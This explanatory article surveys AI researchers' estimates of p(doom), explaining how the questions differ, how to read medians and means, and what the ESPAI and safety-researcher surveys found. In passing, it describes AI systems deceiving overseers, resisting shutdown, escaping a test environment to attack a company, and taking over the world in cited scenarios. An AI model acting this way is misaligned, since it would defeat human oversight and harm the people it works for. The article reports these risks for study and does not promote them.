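# Surveys of AI researchers' p(doom) and the beliefs that predict their estimates

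## What a p(doom) survey measures

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of X. "Doom" could happen in several ways. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists people who use powerful AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than humans can understand or contain. Since 2008, researchers have surveyed AI researchers, AI safety specialists and forecasters using versions of the p(doom) question. Some surveys also included questions about related beliefs, such as when AI will match human abilities, to see which beliefs go with high or low estimates.

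The earliest known use of "p(doom)" seems to be a 2009 comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler was wondering why people had so consistently overestimated the probability of doom in general, and he suspected attention-seeking. People who worried about AI later adopted the term as shorthand. It reached the press in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, began to warn of AI's dangers. The general public learned of it in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him.

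Public figures' p(doom) estimates cover almost the whole scale. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, while Arc gives "above 95 percent" for Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Much of that gap is real disagreement, but some of the spread in published numbers comes from people estimating different things, which arguments about AI won't resolve.

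All of these numbers are subjective probabilities, meaning that they express degrees of belief. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that someone who gives 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of past cases, or that it is inevitable. People can also give the same number for different reasons. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Another person might reach 10% by multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument.

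A p(doom) also includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as calling the underlying risk "pretty high" but arguing that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Someone who agrees with him can think AI is very dangerous and still give a low p(doom).

### Outcome, deadline and condition

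Every p(doom) combines an outcome, a deadline and a condition, even if the speaker doesn't state them. Isaac King objects to the term in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) because it can mean the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds AI of a certain level. He argues that these probabilities could be very different and depend on different disagreements.

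The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, shows how much questions can vary within one questionnaire. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. One question was about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each participant also received one of three questions about extinction. The table compares these questions with a definition from economics and Hubinger's public estimate.

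| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, long-run impact | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | HLMI exists at some point |
| ESPAI 2023, extinction, general wording | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None |
| ESPAI 2023, extinction, control wording | The same harm, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | None | None |
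| ESPAI 2023, extinction, dated wording | As in the general wording | Next 100 years | None |
| Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Extinction | Within the 21st century | None |
| Hubinger, in Axios | Extinction | Next decade | None |

**Outcome.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. Under these definitions, an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe but would not count as doom. Survey respondents asked about an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome have to decide for themselves whether to include such a pandemic.

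Existential risks also include permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but irreversibly loses control over its future. The LessWrong post *taboo p doom* argues for giving extinction and disempowerment separate probabilities, because preventing them plausibly requires different measures and there is little reason to start from the same prior for both. The distinction can change an estimate a great deal. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction.

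A person's p(doom) depends on the period the question covers. Someone who thinks AI carries a constant 0.2% risk of extinction per year should answer about 2% for the next ten years, about 18% for the next hundred, and close to 100% if there is no deadline. Answers can also vary with the period when the yearly risk isn't constant. If a person is consistent, their estimate with a deadline can't exceed their estimate without one. Likewise, their answer to the ESPAI question about loss of control shouldn't exceed their answer to the general question, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

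**Condition.** A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Growiec and Prettner write p(doom|TAI) for the probability of extinction following the arrival of transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can outperform humans at every economically valuable task. Many other people use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or surpasses humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though each survey defines it in its own way. If only AGI could bring doom, the two kinds of estimate fit together like this:

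P(doom by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(doom by 2100 | AGI by 2100)

Two people can both have an unconditional p(doom) of 10% even though one thinks AGI is twice as dangerous as the other does. For example, the first might think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 20% chance of causing doom if it does, while the second is certain that AGI will arrive by then and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing doom.

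### Timelines, takeoff and alignment

A **timeline** is the date by which a person expects HLMI or AGI, usually the date by which they give it a 50% chance of arriving. A short timeline means they expect it soon. Growiec and Prettner cite sources that put the arrival of transformative AI as early as 2027 and as late as 2047. A short timeline might raise p(doom) because it leaves less time to make AI safe. It can also raise p(doom) simply because AI has more years in which to cause a catastrophe, but only if the question has a deadline. If the deadline is 2100, AI that arrives in 2030 has seventy years, while AI that arrives in 2090 has ten.

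**Takeoff speed** is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff usually do so because they expect a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research, including research on AI, and so speed up their own improvement. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about a version in which this loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

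Researchers who expect a fast takeoff may have a higher p(doom) because a fast takeoff would leave little room for learning from mistakes. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try, because it cannot intervene afterwards. A slow takeoff would give developers more failures to study while the systems are still weak enough to correct. But Growiec and Prettner also describe firms handing over decisions to AI bit by bit, under pressure from competitors that have already done so, and this could happen at any takeoff speed.

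**Alignment** means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is hard both to state those goals correctly and to get the system to adopt them in training. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's formulation of the problem: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Growiec and Prettner use a stricter definition, calling AI aligned if its goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that reliably pursued a dictator's goals would meet the first definition but not the second, so two people who expect the same behavior from AI systems can still disagree about how hard alignment is.

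People who expect AI to become powerful and alignment to fail have an obvious reason for a high p(doom), but believing that alignment is easy does not necessarily lead to a low one. Grey and Segerie count misalignment as one cause of AI risk alongside deliberate misuse and AI's effects on whole societies, such as a concentration of power. Solving alignment would leave much of the danger from the other two causes.

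### Median, mean and the share above a threshold

Suppose ten people answer a p(doom) question as follows, in percent:

0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 14, 30, 80

The median is the middle of the ordered list, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 150 divided by 10, or 15%. It is three times the median because two people, at 30% and 80%, contribute 110 of the 150 points. If the most worried person had not answered, the mean would have been about 8% and the median would still have been 5%.

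Both figures are valid. The median describes a person in the middle of the group. The mean takes into account how high or low each estimate is, and it suits a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. But the headline "experts put the risk at 15%" would describe this group badly, since eight of the ten gave a lower number.

Survey reports therefore often add the share of people at or above some threshold. Four of the ten gave at least 10%, but only three gave more than 10%. The difference can be larger in real surveys, because people like round numbers and many answers are exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the same figures as "greater than 10%" in the text and "10% or higher" in the chart. A threshold share also doesn't show how far above the threshold people are. It would still be 40% here if the person who said 80% had said 12%.

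### Correlation, prediction and cause

Researchers often use the correlation coefficient, r, to measure how closely two answers move together. It ranges from −1, where the plotted answers lie exactly on a falling straight line, to +1, where they lie exactly on a rising one. At 0, the answers have no straight-line relation.

Take five invented respondents:

| Years until AGI | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
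|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom), in percent | 25 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

People with longer timelines tend to give lower estimates, but the person at 20 years doesn't fit the pattern. The calculation of r starts with how far each person's answers are above or below the averages, which are 15 years and 15%. Multiplying each person's two differences and adding up the products gives −125. Dividing that sum by a measure of the total spread gives r. This measure is the square root of the product of two sums of squared differences, one for each question. Both sums are 250, so r is −125/250, or −0.5.

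The square of r, here 0.25, is the share of variance that the two answers have in common. If we guessed a p(doom) of 15% for everybody, the squared errors would add up to 250. The best straight line through the points, which lowers the guess by half a percentage point for every extra year in the timeline, reduces that total by a quarter, to 187.5. A straight-line relationship with timelines does not account for the other three quarters of the disagreement about p(doom). Squaring is useful for interpreting small correlations, since an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9% of the variance and an r of 0.2 to 4%.

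A belief can predict someone's p(doom) without causing it. Short timelines might correlate with high p(doom) because people reason from their timelines to their p(doom), because people who already fear AI pay more attention to evidence that it is coming soon, or because both beliefs come from the same friends and reading. The correlation would look similar in each case, but changing someone's mind about timelines would have a large effect on their p(doom) only in the first. Writers on AI risk call a belief a crux if changing it would substantially change the person's p(doom).

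Finding cruxes takes more than one round of answers from different people. Researchers can follow the same people as their views shift, or show new evidence to some of them and compare their answers with the others'. They can also ask each person for estimates under different assumptions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters considered specific scenarios of AI progress for many of the questions. The institute says that this partially identifies the additional risk from rapid near-term progress. The identification is only partial because a scenario of rapid progress may also lead a forecaster to assume other things about the world, and people can be wrong about what they would believe if the scenario came true.

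### The three populations

Surveys of p(doom) have reached three main groups, the largest of which is published machine-learning researchers. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at one of five conferences or in one journal, whether or not they were interested in AI risk. They caution that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will affect how AI develops.

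**AI safety specialists** work on preventing AI catastrophes through technical research or policy, some of them at AI companies. They probably know the arguments best. But many chose the field because they found those arguments convincing, so a high average p(doom) among them partly reflects who enters the field.

**Forecasters** qualify by their record of predicting events, and most have no background in AI. The best known are superforecasters, whom researchers select for outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments use questions about the near future so that the answers can be checked. It is unclear how well the skill carries over to an event that has never happened and may be decades away.

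The groups these surveys sample can overlap. A safety researcher at an AI company who published at a major machine-learning conference in 2022 could have received invitations to both ESPAI and a survey of safety specialists.

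## Estimates from published machine-learning researchers

In the latest ESPAI, researchers who publish at leading AI venues gave a median p(doom) of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The better-known median of 5% is from 2023. AI Impacts collected the new answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. They are the most recent answers from this group, but they predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The incident intensified the debate about AI risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

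### From invitation to estimate

AI Impacts finds survey respondents through lists of published papers. In 2016 and 2022, it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences. In 2023, it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team looks for an email address for every author who published in these venues in the preceding year and writes to each one. This way, nobody has to judge who counts as an expert, and the survey doesn't spread among like-minded friends.

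AI Impacts keeps its survey invitation vague on purpose, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Researchers get an advance notice, many reminders and an offer of about $50 for about 15 minutes of their time. AI Impacts also tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they interpreted each one and how they were arriving at an answer.

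The survey has too many questions for one person, so each respondent gets a random selection of them. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Because the selection is random, the group answering each question is a fair sample of all respondents, though chance affects a smaller group's results more.

Every respondent gets two questions about catastrophe. In the long-run question, they divide 100% among five possible effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. At the end of the survey, they get one of the three extinction questions, and about half get the one with the general wording.

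AI Impacts takes the median and mean of the risk answers. For the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to get a probability for every year. It averages everyone's curves, and the published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

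That date may not be the one a typical respondent expects. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2042 and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, so the pooled date is 2042, even though one of them expects HLMI well before then and the other well after. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059 to 2060, so published tables differ.

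### Results of the four rounds

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions are identical to those of the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The risk column below uses the general extinction wording, except for 2016, when AI Impacts asked only the long-run question. The 2016 counts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018).

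| Round | Venues | Invitations | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Median 5% (long-run question) |
| 2022 | 2 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | Median 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

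The 2024 row comes from Portfolio's account of the AI Impacts paper. SMARTmania also gives a median of 10%, with a mean of 18% and a response rate of about 10%. The 2023 mean comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares a Harvard audience with the 1,321 researchers who answered the general wording of the question.

All of the risk figures combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts added that phrase to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if people survived, so it doesn't know how much of a respondent's 10% is for extinction. It suspects the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other risks when they had the chance.

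The expected date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, then moved more than a decade closer in a single year. AI Impacts ran the 2023 round in October, less than a year after ChatGPT launched. The date moved another five years closer in the 2024 round, which reduced the expected wait to 18 years, from 45 in 2016.

This shift is much larger than the change in forecasts for particular tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine-learning paper, in both 2022 and 2023. On average, the expected date moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Researchers may have changed their minds about how the tasks add up to general ability, or their HLMI answers may reflect the general mood more than any detailed forecast.

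Another reason not to rely on the exact HLMI date is that respondents give a far later one when asked about jobs. In the 2024 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The gap was even larger in earlier rounds, and AI Impacts does not know what causes it.

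In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent did not expect a fast takeoff but considered it quite possible, and gave the feedback-loop argument for one about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession was 10% two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 60% thirty years after. These answers are hard to reconcile. Someone could accept the feedback loop but expect it to take more than two years to produce such AI, or could find the argument more convincing than the forecast it implies.

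### The rise from 5% to 10%

The median risk estimate stayed at 5% when the forecast date for HLMI jumped forward in 2023, then doubled to 10% between October 2023 and December 2024, when the date moved by only five years. The mean rose by only about an eighth over the same period, from 16.2% to 18.3%, which suggests that researchers' concern grew much less than the change in the median implies.

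The most likely reason for the difference is that respondents round their answers. Many say exactly 5% or 10%, and few choose a number in between. If 51 of 100 respondents say 5% or less and 49 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

A similar difference had already appeared within the 2022 round, when the median was 10% for the question about losing control of AI and 5% for the general question, even though the general question covers more ways for AI to cause the same harm. Grace (2022), reporting the results for AI Impacts, suggested that this might be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. If it was still close to that divide in 2023, a small increase in concern would have been enough to move it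 across.

In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. This figure pools 1,489 answers across all three extinction wordings, so it is not exactly comparable to results for the general wording alone. The majority is narrow enough that if a few more respondents in every hundred had said 5% instead, the pooled median would have been 5% too.

Chance could also account for some of the rise in the mean. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their mean, is probably between 22 and 25 percentage points, because many answers are near zero and a long tail extends towards 100%. Given that spread, the margin of error for the difference between the two means is about two points if about half of the 2024 respondents got the general wording, as in 2023. The actual difference is 2.1 points, at the edge of what chance alone would produce.

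ESPAI doesn't follow the same people over time, so a change in the sample could explain some of the rise between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The 2024 round went to people who had published in 2023, and a smaller share of them replied, so the views of those who answered could differ more from the views of those who didn't. New venues can't explain the rise, because AI Impacts drew on the same six in both rounds. It had added four of them between 2022 and 2023, and researchers from those four had similar opinions to researchers from NeurIPS and ICML.

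The pool of authors may also be changing. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at these venues. If those researchers are more worried than academics, their shrinking share would lower ESPAI's risk figures and hide part of a real rise. If they are less worried, it would exaggerate the rise.

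AI Impacts removed 472 (23%) of the 2,052 people who responded in 2024, because it had invited them by mistake. Its *FAQ* on the 2023 round's method doesn't mention a similar step. If the 2023 analysis included such people and they tended to give low estimates, removing them in 2024 would raise the median even if no one had changed their mind.

The effect would have to be large, though. If 45% of all respondents gave estimates of at least 10% in 2023, and removing mistaken invitees explains the whole increase to 51%, those invitees would have to give such estimates only about 25% of the time, half as often as the genuine authors. Such a gap seems unlikely, since in 2023 even respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. Still, a smaller effect could have combined with rounding to move the median.

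Some researchers probably became more worried. The share who would prefer AI progress to be "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Rounding to 5 and 10 can't explain this rise because the question was multiple choice, but a change in the sample could. The present evidence makes a modest rise in concern plausible, but not a doubling. The best test would be to apply the same exclusions to both rounds and compare the whole distributions for the general wording.

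### The spread of answers

Researchers disagreed widely on the long-run question in 2022. Grace reports that 25% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. Only the remaining 27% gave answers in between, so most answers were not close to the median of 5%.

The answers in the newest round are just as spread out. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles for a December 2024 survey whose date and median match ESPAI's. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and three quarters gave 25% or less. The highest answers were 100%. This spread is consistent with Portfolio's report that 26% of respondents gave 25% or more.

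These quartiles imply that the most worried quarter of respondents contributes at least half of the 18.2% mean. If the other three quarters had all answered as high as the quartiles allow, at 1%, 10% and 25% respectively, they would contribute 9 points. The top quarter must supply the remaining 9.2 points, so its average answer must be at least 37%. Since most people in the other groups will have answered below their group's maximum, the top quarter's average is probably closer to 50%. The mean is therefore high mainly because a sizeable minority considers doom about as likely as not, rather than because the typical researcher is very worried.

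An answer of 0% might not mean that the person thinks doom is impossible. People typing in a percentage tend to think in whole numbers, so someone who believes the chance is one in a million might well enter 0. AI Impacts accepts that many of the answers at 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely affect the mean. It is more skeptical that people who answer 5% also mean something tiny, because they could easily have entered 0 or 1 instead. It would also be strange if all the 5% answers were mistakes of this kind while the many answers above 10% were sincere.

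Researchers can have a high p(doom) and still be optimistic about AI overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these respondents, whom Grace and colleagues call net optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Many researchers apparently expect HLMI to have enormous effects but are unsure whether they will be good or bad, so dividing researchers into optimists and "doomers" would misdescribe much of the group.

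Hanania concludes from the spread that outsiders can't defer to the experts, because the field can't agree on anything. The survey indeed gives no good reason to prefer 10% to 2% or 30%. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough and says that, because they vary so much, individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average. But the survey is strong evidence that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, even if every individual estimate is badly calibrated. AI Impacts points out that people have often claimed nobody in the field does.

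### Risk estimates and preferred policies

Researchers who give substantial p(doom) estimates don't all want AI to slow down. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A person could reasonably give a p(doom) of 10% and still want faster development. They might expect AI to cure diseases, think a slowdown would only hand the lead to less careful developers, or think the danger is far off and the next five years will have little effect on it.

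There is much more agreement about safety research. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should prioritize it more. That share rose to 69% in 2022 and 72% in the 2024 round. The rise began well before ChatGPT and continued while the median p(doom) stayed at 5%, which suggests that support for safety research doesn't depend on a high p(doom). It is also easier to support, since it costs respondents nothing and may even fund their work.

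More respondents were concerned about misinformation than about doom. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers are compatible with their p(doom) estimates, because people can be more concerned about a harm they consider nearly certain than about a much worse one they give a 10% chance.

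*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In ESPAI, 34% chose a slower pace, but the gap could be due to a different question or sample as easily as to a change of opinion.

### Two surveys with other questions

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey conducted in late 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds, which sampled much the same population and found a lower p(doom). The team contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and recontacted participants in the 2016 ESPAI to track how their forecasts had changed. The survey asked about machines that could do every or almost every task that humans can do. This is a lower bar than HLMI because it allows a few exceptions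 and does not require the machines to be better or cheaper than humans. The newly surveyed researchers gave such machines a 50% chance by 2060, close to ESPAI's dates for HLMI in 2016 and 2022. Among the 2016 participants, the date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with ESPAI's 5%. A difference in the question or in who replied is a simpler explanation than researchers becoming less worried by 2019 and then more worried again by 2022. Grace describes the question as similar to ESPAI's but not identical. This median is also a round number near the bottom of the scale, so a modest shift in the answers could have moved it from 5% to 2%, just as a modest shift could move the ESPAI median from 5% to 10%.

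In the spring of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and from which chatbots emerged. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements. They also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, which is why the survey was called the NLP Community Metasurvey. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the results. Of the 480 people who took part, 327 had at least two recent publications at the field's main venues, and the headline results are based on them.

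Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed at least weakly with the statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure is not an estimate of p(doom), because humanity might recover from a nuclear war, and people who consider an outcome plausible might give it a probability of 1% or 40%.

In the same year, 48% of ESPAI respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Oddly, that is larger than the share of NLP researchers who called a lesser catastrophe plausible. NLP researchers may have been less worried than other machine-learning researchers, and their question covered only this century, which probably lowered agreement somewhat. The question format may also explain some of the gap. Agreeing with a statement about catastrophe means taking a side in a controversy, while someone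 filling in percentages for five outcomes can put 10% on the worst one without feeling they have said anything alarming.

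## Estimates from AI safety researchers and staff of AI companies

People who work on AI safety generally give higher estimates than the researchers in ESPAI. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in the field, the median estimate was 25%, compared with 10% in the latest ESPAI round. Surveys of this group are small and each used a different question, so the medians in the table aren't evidence of a trend.

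| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, July 2008 | Conference attendees | Human extinction | Superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse and war | None | 10% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | The same 75 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse and war | 50 years | 5% |
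| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | A future worth drastically less than it could have been | Too little technical safety research | None | 20% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | The same 44 | A future worth drastically less than it could have been | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | None | 30% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% |

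### The 2008 conference

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, ran an informal survey at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford. The attendees were interested in many dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war. For each danger, they estimated the probability that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median estimate was 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause.

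The median probability that AI would kill at least a billion people was also 5%, so the typical attendee apparently thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For engineered pandemics, the medians were 10% for a billion deaths but only 2% for extinction.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. For example, they excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero. If so, the true medians were lower.

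### How researchers divided the risk among scenarios

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at AI safety and governance organizations. They received 75 replies (56%) and published the results in 2021. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI counted as the cause if handling it differently would have prevented the catastrophe, so a nuclear war that would not have happened without AI could qualify.

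The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%, which suggests that respondents expected about half of the risk to come after 2070.

Clarke and his colleagues mainly wanted to know which kind of catastrophe researchers had in mind. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

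- A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, as in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future. This scenario comes from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. This also comes from Christiano's essay.
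- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that would not otherwise have been catastrophic.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios". The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but this doesn't mean that the typical researcher considered them equally likely. Almost two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Even for the *Superintelligence* scenario, which had received the most scrutiny, the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%.

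Adding up the medians understates how worried people were about misaligned AI, because they favored different scenarios. The medians for the three scenarios in which AI pursues the wrong goals add up to less than 40%, but when Clarke's team added up each person's answers, the median total was 50%. Suppose three people each give 60% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two. All three put the total at 70%, but the median for every scenario is 5%, so the medians add up to only 15%.

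The "other scenarios" option had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described what they meant, and most of their descriptions did not match any published scenario. Leaving room for surprises is reasonable for an unprecedented event, but it meant that critics could not examine a substantial part of what these researchers feared.

Respondents had little confidence in their own answers. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). Someone could be unsure how to divide the risk and still be fairly sure of the total.

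Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now gave the *Superintelligence* scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. They had not necessarily become less worried about AI overall, because the probabilities of the scenarios had to add up to 100%. A researcher who had come to take war or misuse more seriously would have had to lower the probability of another scenario.

### Bensinger's two questions

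Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in May 2021. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about alignment. Bensinger invited about 117 people, and 44 of them (38%) answered.

Bensinger asked two questions about the chance that the future would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, each with a different cause. One cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, where "enough" meant a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. The other was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

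The median was 20% for too little research and 30% for AI not doing what its deployers intended, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Several respondents said their second number was higher because researchers might find a solution that AI developers then fail to use. One person gave 20% and 90%, reasoning that safety research is necessary but far from sufficient. Other pairs of answers ranged from 1.9% and 2%, given by someone who was 94% sure that humans would build AGI, to 98% and 96%.

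Before the survey, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would answer above 10% on a question like the one about too little research. Only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organizations (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, but acknowledged that he should have been less confident.

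These answers are hard to reconcile with those Clarke's team had collected nine months earlier. A respondent who gave the median answers in Clarke's survey would have put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and attributed half of that to misaligned AI, which implies a 5% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Bensinger asked a similar question about AI not doing what its deployers intended, and the median answer was 30%, six times as high.

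People from MIRI made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. The five had a mean of 80% on the question about deployers' intentions, but leaving them out would lower the overall mean only from 40% to about 35%. The response format may also have contributed to the difference. Clarke's team offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal, while Bensinger let people type any number. People who knew that Bensinger's own estimate was high may also have been more willing to answer, or to give a high number.

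### The 2026 Summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only event for leaders in reducing existential risk. In February 2026, its organizers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Critics objected that the invitation list favored people with similar views.

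The mean estimate was 34% and the median was 25%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but nine people gave 70% or more.

The question didn't mention AI, so the estimates cover anything that could end humanity or permanently take away its control, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and are not strictly p(doom) estimates. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, since the next question was about AGI. They typically expected AGI by 2033, and those who expected it sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates of the risk. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses.

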